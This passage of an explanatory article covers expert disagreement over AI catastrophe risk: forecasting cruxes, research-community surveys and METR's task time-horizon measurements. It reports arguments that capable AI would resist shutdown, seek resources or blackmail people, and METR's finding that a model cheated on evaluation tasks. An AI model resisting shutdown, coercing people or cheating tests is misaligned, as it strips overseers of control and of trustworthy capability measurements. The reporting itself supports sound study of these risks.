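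The evaluators' findings come closest to being a shared crux because the sceptics would take them seriously. If the evaluators found dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments about what AI might do but said that real demonstrations could change their minds. However, they gave this demonstration only a 1% chance, so it adds little to the *expected* narrowing. Most of the narrowing would come from the evaluators finding nothing, which would lower the median concerned estimate from 25% to about 23%. A positive finding would instead push Blake and Yael further apart. Some concerned participants said it would reassure them a little, because it would mean evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time.

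Apart from that question, the two groups mostly found different questions informative. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become much more worried by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. In expectation, this question would widen the gap between the groups more than any other. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people expected trusted colleagues to change their minds only for good reasons than that they were just deferring to their own side.

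Several popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would not have changed their forecast based on whether the US economy grew by 4% a year, whether the government required developers to test AI systems before release, or whether AI wrote review articles and top-ten phone apps by itself.

Events before 2030 might settle more than 5% of the dispute, because that figure is for a single question and nobody asked participants how they would respond if several surprising things happened together. Most of the forecasts took about ten minutes each, and better wording might have produced better cruxes. The sceptics also had to expect small changes in their estimates, whatever the questions. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to any news that would raise it to 1% or more, because otherwise her estimate would already be above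 0.1%.

### What happens after human-level AI

Participants disagreed much less about whether very capable AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. (The year 2100 is a generous deadline, so one person might have had 2035 in mind and another 2090.)

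The organisers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world, with as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom (out of 11) said it would never happen.

Sceptics who expected machines to outdo people at nearly all mental work within the century had several reasons to think people would stay in charge for centuries more. The last few per cent of tasks might be important and very hard to automate, as they have been with self-driving cars. Power in the physical world might depend on robots, which the sceptics expected to lag well behind software. Firms and governments might decide not to use the machines, or find them too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used,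 compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. The concerned group replied that human-level AI would speed up AI research itself, and that a machine without a body could act through computer systems or people it paid or blackmailed.

Speed matters a good deal in this dispute, mainly the speed of takeoff and diffusion, which come after human-level ability. Even here, the dates only partly measure expected speed, because someone who thinks AI will always be a tool under human control would answer "never" however fast she expected it to improve.

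The forecasts of economic growth show the same difficulty. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Every sceptic's forecast was lower than every concerned participant's. The groups plainly disagreed about speed, but participants also disagreed about what such growth would imply. Ten of the 22 said it would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some thought an economy growing that fast must contain dangerously capable AI, while others thought such growth would show that people had learned to control AI.

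Participants came closer to agreeing about a slowdown. If annual investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level or less by 2030, the median estimate of catastrophe would fall from 25% to 10% in the concerned group and from 0.1% to 0.05% among the sceptics. Many sceptics expected very powerful AI eventually, so they thought slower progress made the danger more likely to arrive after 2100. The answers also reflect whatever else would have to be true in a world where investment collapsed, so they don't prove that either group thought cutting investment would make people safer.

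The groups looked most alike when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included human extinction, a halving of the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would bring about at least one of them, and the sceptics gave 30%. Measured this way, much of the dispute seems to be about *when*. The concerned group put 35% on the period before 2100 and only 4% on the nine centuries after it, while the sceptics put 7.6% on the period before 2100, 12% on the following century and 20% on the rest. (These are medians for separate questions, so they don't add up exactly.)

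But the organisers had changed both the period and the list of outcomes, and most of the apparent agreement comes from the longer list. The concerned group's final estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 167 times the sceptics'. For the longer list of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high. Extending the period to a thousand years then reduced the ratio to 1.3. The groups still disagreed widely about extinction itself. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would intentionally wipe out humanity by 2100 was 12%, compared with 0.02% among the sceptics.

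Much of that difference concerned what a very capable AI system would want. Concerned participants argued that it would seek resources and resist shutdown to achieve almost any goal, as Russell's coffee robot does, and that people might be in its way. The sceptics accepted that this was possible but saw no reason to think it likely. One of them pointed out that people dislike cockroaches but have never tried to exterminate them all. The sceptics also thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard and that society would respond to early signs of danger. But the difficulty of killing the last few survivors cannot explain the whole gap, because when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group still gave 32% and the sceptics 1%.

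These disagreements rested on different ideas about which precedents are relevant. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. Neither is a forecast about AI, and it is hard to think of an event before 2030 that would refute either.

Some sceptics gave low estimates but were still concerned about AI. One said a 1% risk was high. Another thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

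### Who took part

Twenty-two people is a very small sample, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed. The medians therefore don't measure how common either view is. Many of the cruxes could easily have ranked higher or lower with slightly different participants, although Rosenberg and colleagues found that some of the best ones still ranked high after allowing for chance.

Recruitment is a bigger problem. The concerned participants came largely through the funder's network and the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common, so they may share assumptions that other worried researchers don't have. The sceptics were mostly generalist forecasters, with only two domain experts among them, so the project could not separate the effect of being sceptical from that of not working on AI. A machine-learning researcher who builds AI systems and thinks the danger is exaggerated,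 as LeCun does, might have argued quite differently from a superforecaster who reasons from historical base rates.

The preparation was also lopsided, as the organisers gave the sceptics extra reading on why AI might be dangerous and arranged sessions with outside AI risk experts, mostly for the sceptics' benefit. This was a sensible way to test whether the sceptics had simply missed the argument, but less useful for finding out what might persuade the concerned group.

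The sceptics' very low figures also call for some caution, because people are not good at telling such small numbers apart. One participant began at 0.0000001%, or one in a billion. Differences between numbers this small affect measures of uncertainty on a logarithmic scale more than measures in percentage points.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four measures of progress. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU tests knowledge across academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

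| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but they were surprised as well. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, participants in a later survey who looked only about a year ahead came much closer. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low on tests of computer use and cybersecurity, and too high on a programming test.

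Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, because the superforecasters made up for their errors on AI on other topics. The tournament results are therefore not a clear victory for the people who worry about AI. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. In 2024, for example, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

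Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The first rule resembles the sceptics' tendency to expect slow change. It did well across the full set of questions, partly because many of them concerned unlikely events that did not happen. But on AI progress, the superforecasters' caution made their forecasts badly wrong.

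When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on questions about the years up to 2025 with their estimates of existential risk by 2100, the correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the less accurate ones. This is only weak evidence, since 38 questions on assorted topics may not measure the skill that matters for AI. Still, nobody can yet use the scores to decide whose estimate of the danger to trust.

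In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy on its forecasting test. One of the candidate cruxes in 2023 was a question about AI's forecasting skill. The median sceptic expected to raise her estimate of catastrophe only to 0.20% if AI met the standard set in that question.

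The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, along with most of the cruxes from the adversarial collaboration. One of the tournament questions is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

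## Separate research communities with different assumptions

The two sides in the 2023 collaboration reasoned from different precedents, and eight weeks of argument hardly changed that. Researchers also learn what to worry about, and what to accept as proof, from the people they work with. Some specialise in catastrophic risk, a field usually called *AI safety*. Others study the harms AI already does, a field called *AI ethics*, while most people in machine learning do neither.

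### What each group counts as evidence

Safety researchers mainly ask what happens once AI is capable enough to compete with humanity for control. Ethics researchers study problems such as biased decisions, deepfakes and the loss of privacy. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls this mostly a difference of emphasis. (He is a mathematician who says his own sympathies lie mostly with safety.)

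People often call the two sets of concerns "long-term" and "near-term". Häggström thinks these labels have become misleading, because many leading experts now believe the critical breakthrough could come this decade. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, add that "near-term" is also wrong, because bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future. They trace much of the dispute to different estimates of how likely people are to lose control of AI. Safety researchers generally think this will become possible if the technology keeps developing, while ethics researchers consider the risk negligible for the foreseeable future. This is partly a disagreement about the pace of progress, but the groups also have different values. Safety research tends to be utilitarian and gives weight to future generations, whereas ethics research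 gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Someone who shares the ethics researchers' values could expect AGI in five years and still want to work on discrimination.

The groups also use different evidence. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. The study argues that safety research neglects harm to Black people, and it defines safety narrowly, as work on highly capable systems. These are the shares of papers that used each kind of method or evidence:

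| Method or evidence | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Ethics researchers are much more likely to study people and deployed systems, but most of their papers also rely on automated measurement. Few of the safety papers were directly about catastrophe. Only 28 of 2,182 dealt mainly with controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. The count left out preprints and company reports, where more of this work may appear.

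About 91% of the papers fell outside both fields. Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, borrows a distinction from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt that helps explain the views of many researchers who wrote them. Researchers who take an "engineering" approach start from faults in existing systems and ask which will get worse. Those who take a "philosophy" approach reason about very advanced systems and accept thought experiments about things no current system could do. A researcher who trusts only the first approach may see little evidence of catastrophic risk, even if she expects AGI soon.

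### Tool or agent

Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10% of them (111) took part. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The answers to six of them show what lies behind the "tool" and "agent" clusters:

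| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety (mean) | Academia (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
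| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The pace of progress is only part of what divides safety researchers from academics. They were 1.3 points apart on whether AGI is too remote to worry about, and 1.6 points apart on whether people could always switch it off. Industry respondents thought AGI was slightly less remote than academics did, but they were the most inclined to call the risks overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% of respondents thought AGI was too far away to worry about but also wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks. They may have been thinking of disasters that don't require AGI.

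Most respondents (63%) had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or had heard only the name. The idea is a general form of Russell's argument about the coffee robot. A system's final goal is what it pursues for its own sake, and its instrumental goals are steps towards it. Some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal. Häggström's examples include staying switched on, acquiring resources, improving one's own abilities and preventing anyone from changing the final goal. The argument doesn't depend on when very capable systems arrive.

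Respondents who knew the idea were less likely to think the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Concern could also lead people to read the research, since worried people have more reason to read about alignment than people who think it is nonsense. Or familiarity and concern could both come from having colleagues who talk about the subject.

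Field also ran a small experiment, giving each respondent one of four short texts at random, including an excerpt from Russell and a news article that avoided discussing existential risk. Opinions changed too little to show that any text had an effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, and one short passage teaches little, but the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration read far more and barely changed their views either.

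The averages for safety researchers are the least reliable. This group made up about 9% of the sample, or roughly ten people, and most came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Each of the group's nine published averages is a whole number divided by seven (1.86 is 13 ÷ 7), so probably only seven people answered these questions.

### Arguments on a podcast

Field's statements cannot show which beliefs support which others. Koçak and colleagues tried to find out in their study of podcast episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and broke the arguments into premises. A third model compared their work and wrote the final version. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. They also filled in premises that guests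 had left unstated, including 42.5% of the value judgements.

The models then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different guest, and found 7,526 pairs whose conclusions contradicted each other. Within each pair, the models looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain if the others were settled. On average, 40.1% of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about current facts and 11.1% about values.

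The 25.7% doesn't measure how much speed matters, because a forecast can be about anything in the future and some causal claims are about pace. Ten guests made the common optimistic argument that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. A common pessimistic argument was that the technology will outpace human oversight. LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement about how fast capability will arrive was a root disagreement, and four others depended on it. But twelve guests argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, which could be true however fast AI progresses.

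Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. They worked from summaries written by the models and did not check the later classification of disagreements. In an earlier version of the study, Koçak and colleagues reported no significant disagreement on moral values about existential risk. In the September 2026 revision, they report that such disagreements exist but are less common than the number of value judgements in the arguments would suggest.

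Podcast guests are a poor sample of researchers. One host chose them, some are not AI experts, and people who enjoy a three-hour interview may argue differently from those who avoid one. The method also compares only people who reach opposite conclusions on the same topic, so it would miss an ethics researcher who objects that extinction is the wrong topic. The detailed comparisons covered extinction, jobs and personal relationships, but not discrimination or surveillance. The finding that values matter little therefore applies to the dispute over how dangerous AI is, and values may matter much more in deciding which dangers deserve attention first.

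### Who writes papers with whom

Assumptions can go unchallenged when the people who hold them rarely work with people who don't. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for this kind of separation in 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They categorized papers by their keywords and authors by their papers, then mapped who had written with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same category.

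That figure probably overstates the separation. The labels and the links come from the same papers, so two people who have only published together automatically get the same label. Also, 51% of these authors had worked on both safety and ethics, while 27% had worked only on safety and 22% only on ethics.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the division between the two fields.

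The evidence of distance between safety and ethics researchers is similarly mixed. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, fewer than the 21.5% in a randomly labelled network. But pairs of ethics researchers were even less likely to be that close (15.0%). The fields also share many conferences. Silva found that 97.1% of safety papers and 65.8% of ethics papers appeared at general machine-learning and language-technology venues. Researchers in the two fields may therefore read each other's work without writing papers together.

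### Employers, funders and peers

Working in a group may change what people believe, but people also join groups they already agree with. This makes it hard to test any explanation based on careers, money or colleagues.

The best evidence on how researchers' views differ by employer comes from interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers may be less sceptical because they get early access to strong systems and have a stake in the technology, and people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to take such jobs. The interviews cannot separate these causes.

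It is even harder to predict how an employer's interests would affect beliefs about *risk*, because a company might want its staff to play down the danger to protect its products, or to play it up because dangerous technology sounds powerful. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, industry researchers' answers about risk differed little from those of other respondents.

The argument about funding is mostly about whether safety research takes money and attention from ethics research. Bristow and colleagues report that ethics researchers often say it does, while some on the safety side dispute this. Häggström points out that publicity for one field could instead increase the money and attention available to both. He cites two early studies. One found that ethics gained attention and resources during 2023, after a burst of publicity about existential risk, although the gain could have other causes.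 The other, an experiment, found that people gave more support to work on ethics problems after being exposed to safety concerns.

Neither study tests whether grants change what researchers believe, but there is evidence that funding and recruitment overlap. Field's safety respondents came largely from the programme that paid for his survey, and the 2023 collaboration found many of its worried participants through its funder's network. This overlap makes it hard to distinguish a funder's influence from convictions people already held.

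The concerned forecasters in that collaboration expected to lower their estimates sharply if alignment researchers they trusted did so. Safety researchers have also worried about groupthink. When *Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 of them, between March 2023 and February 2024, what mistakes their field had made, common answers included being too insular, thinking too little for themselves and relying too much on theory. These are opinions and don't measure how much researchers influence one another. Showing that someone learned a belief from colleagues, as chemists learn most of their chemistry, doesn't show that the belief is false.

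### More than two camps

Bristow and colleagues describe the "ethics" and "safety" camps as stereotypes that affect the debate, and argue that few people fit either one. Members of both groups worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, don't trust technology companies to take responsibility, and support many of the same regulations. Bristow and colleagues fear that people who pick a side will stop listening to the other. Häggström adds a third camp, the accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster.

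Field's clusters support the two-camp picture less than they seem to, because they group beliefs rather than people. He linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents must therefore have combined "tool" beliefs with "agent" beliefs. Fifty-seven percent of respondents agreed that some present or future AIs may have a welfare that people should care about, and this opinion hardly followed the divide at all.

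Safety researchers also disagree among themselves, including about speed. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, seven of the 17 interviewees expected the first human-level AI to resemble today's large language models, and four expected something quite different. Four thought a hard takeoff likely and one thought it unlikely. Seven accepted to some degree the scenario in which a misaligned system seizes control, and two rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality and collapsing institutions, which are closer to the usual concerns of AI ethics. The interviewer did not ask everyone every question. He or she also could not interview anyone from MIRI, a historically influential safety organisation that many of the interviewees criticised, so the full range of opinion in the field is probably wider.

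## One measurement of progress, read in opposite ways

Researchers who worry about catastrophe and researchers who don't often argue over the same chart, which plots the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete. The chart comes from METR, a testing organisation, and shows that length doubling every few months. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), techno-optimists cite the chart as evidence that AGI is close, while people worried about safety cite it as evidence that disaster is close. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart reveals almost nothing about either.

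### How METR computes a time horizon

A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure, which has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so successes of one hour and four hours give √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took.
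2. A model attempts every task six times, using software tools. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

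One way to write the curve is *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%.

A model's two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by the time it would take someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. A person who knows the code may need far less time. The model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

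### How fast the horizon doubles

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these rounded figures:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of 228 tasks, and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time was 196 days over the full period but 89 days since 2024. Two other estimates fall in between: Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives about 135 days for the first part of 2025, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon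 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months.

METR calculated the 89-day doubling time before correcting a statistical mistake in March 2026. METR (2026) reported that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. This makes little difference to the trend. If the newest model's horizon fell by 20% and the oldest model's stayed the same, a doubling time of 89 days over two years would become about 93 days.

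The trend also held up in an outside check. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a plausible systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long raises all the horizons by the same factor, so it doesn't change the doubling time.

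However, a constant doubling time may not mean constant progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between GPT-4 and o1, the leading models crossed the easy stretch. The 89-day trend starts partway through that stretch, which may explain some of its speed.

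### From twelve hours to a working month

People who expect rapid change often extend the line. A working month is about 167 hours, and getting there from the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6 takes 3.8 doublings (12 × 2^3.8 ≈ 167). The date depends on which doubling time one uses:

| Doubling time | Time from February 2026 | Month-long horizon reached |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |
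| 4 months | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 207 days | 26 months | April 2028 |

The starting point is just as uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 hours to 66 hours. With a four-month doubling time, the month-long horizon would arrive in five months if the true value is 66 hours, or in 20 months if it is 5 hours. Lee reports that David Rein, a researcher at METR, has warned people to take that noise seriously.

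The calculation also assumes that the trend continues. METR defends its exponential curve by arguing that it fitted the data up to March 2025 far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that growth has shown no sign of slowing. That is a reasonable basis for forecasting a few doublings ahead. But the curve does not account for why the horizon grows, so it cannot be used to predict a slowdown caused by a shortage of money, chips or training data, or a speed-up if AI takes over part of the research.

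Another assumption is that month-long tasks are just longer versions of hour-long ones. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks. But as Lee points out, a month of a programmer's work usually involves other people and changing goals. METR's tasks include very little of either.

### Success half the time

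Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about language models, objected early on, warning in *The latest AI scaling graph* that an intriguing graph doesn't necessarily mean very much. A common complaint concerns the 50% success bar. According to one comment on Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a 50% success rate may be extremely useful to a researcher who checks everything and keeps only the successes, but a company that sends the output straight to customers needs somewhere between 95% and 99.9%.

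METR replies that it also publishes 80% horizons, which are shorter but have grown at a similar rate, so a stricter bar postpones each milestone without changing the trend. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours, roughly the published figures for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The 80% horizon is two doublings behind, so at four months per doubling it would reach 16 hours eight months later.

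The delay is much longer at the success rate a company might need. For this model, *k* in the formula is 1, so the 95% horizon is 16 hours divided by 19, or about 50 minutes, and the 99% horizon is about 10 minutes. Going from 10 minutes to 16 hours would take 6.6 doublings, or more than two years. These last figures are only an illustration, because nobody has checked that the curve keeps its shape so far from its midpoint. METR says measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

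A model with a 50% success rate can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help only with the mixed third. A user who could tell in advance which tasks the model always completes would find it far more dependable than they would expect from the average.

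### Software tasks with clear answers

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they must be self-contained so that a program can score them. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied a similar method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons there also grew exponentially, but from very different levels, and METR warned that much of the data was less robust. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. There is therefore no single horizon for AI, and applying the software figure to law or management is guesswork.

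Witkin argues that even the software tasks are unrealistic. They seldom involve scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences, and never involve other agents to cooperate or compete with. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for this kind of "messiness", and Witkin notes that no model they tested succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. He thinks this should have been the headline result. METR accepts the underlying point, reporting that models do worse on messier tasks and that they perform substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks the answer. But the 30% ceiling applied to models from early 2025 and before, and a low score in one year doesn't rule out a steep rise afterwards.

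METR tried to answer some of these complaints in November 2026 with a new set of tests, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

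Training helps explain the difference. Developers improve models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many solutions and is adjusted to favour those that succeed. This works well when a computer can check the answer at once, as in programming and mathematics. It works much less well when success is hard to define or takes months to appear, as in choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who doubts that AI will transform society quickly, welcomed the new tests and said the weak results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him. People who expect fast progress can reply that models also used to fail at programming. The two sides disagree about whether gains on checkable tasks will carry over to tasks that need much judgement. The old chart offered no evidence on this because it left those tasks out.

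### Too few long tasks, and a model that cheats

The time horizon is least certain for the most capable models, which are the ones people argue about. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in that range. A developer could raise its model's measured horizon by training for a handful of task types. METR's January 2026 set had 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. When METR re-tested models on the new set, most estimates fell within the earlier margins of error, so the small sample had not been badly misleading. But by February METR (2026) called the new set "nearly saturated", and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

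Witkin also objects to the people METR timed, whom he calls a small and biased sample of its researchers' peers. METR says they have about five years' relevant experience on average and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Their times could be too long or too short. METR thinks they are probably longer than an expert would take at work, because the people it timed were new to each project. But it leaves failed attempts out of the average, which makes difficult tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that including the failures would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. He could not test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, those tasks look too short, and the horizon has been growing faster than the chart shows.

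In June 2026 the choice of scoring rule mattered more than any of this. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested on the same setup. R&D World reports three results for the 50% horizon:

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval of 13 to 11,400 hours) |
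| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The lowest and highest are 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. Under the usual rule, Sol's estimate was slightly below the one for Opus 4.6 four months earlier, while under the most generous rule it already exceeded a working month. Readers could pick the first number to argue that progress had stalled, or the last to argue that it was exploding.

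The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, is a sensible default because someone who assigns a task wants it done. But a model that cheats might have been able to do the task properly, so the rule can understate its ability. Counting cheating as success could overstate it enormously. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication because METR had received sensitive information. This gives sceptics on either side a reason to want a test that no developer can veto, though it doesn't show that the staff changed the findings.

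### What happened when developers used AI

In a 2025 randomised trial, METR also found that experienced developers took longer over their tasks when they used AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* puts the slowdown at 19%. So METR found both that the length of tasks AI could do was growing rapidly and that AI made experienced developers slower.

Both findings can be true. The horizon depends on whether a model can finish a self-contained task alone, whereas a trial of this kind measures all the time a developer spends, including explaining the problem, waiting and fixing the model's mistakes. The human baselines also differ. If an expert works ten times faster than a newcomer, a task that METR lists at two hours, based on a newcomer's time, would take her 12 minutes, and she may gain little by handing it to a model.

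The trial found a slowdown with models from early 2025, when the leading model's horizon was about an hour. Opus 4.6's was twelve times as long, so the trial is poor evidence about what developers can do with the tools of late 2026. It is better evidence that a benchmark can't replace a measurement of productivity. Companies' own records can also be read in opposite ways. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from the company's data that the agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

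### A test to agree on in advance

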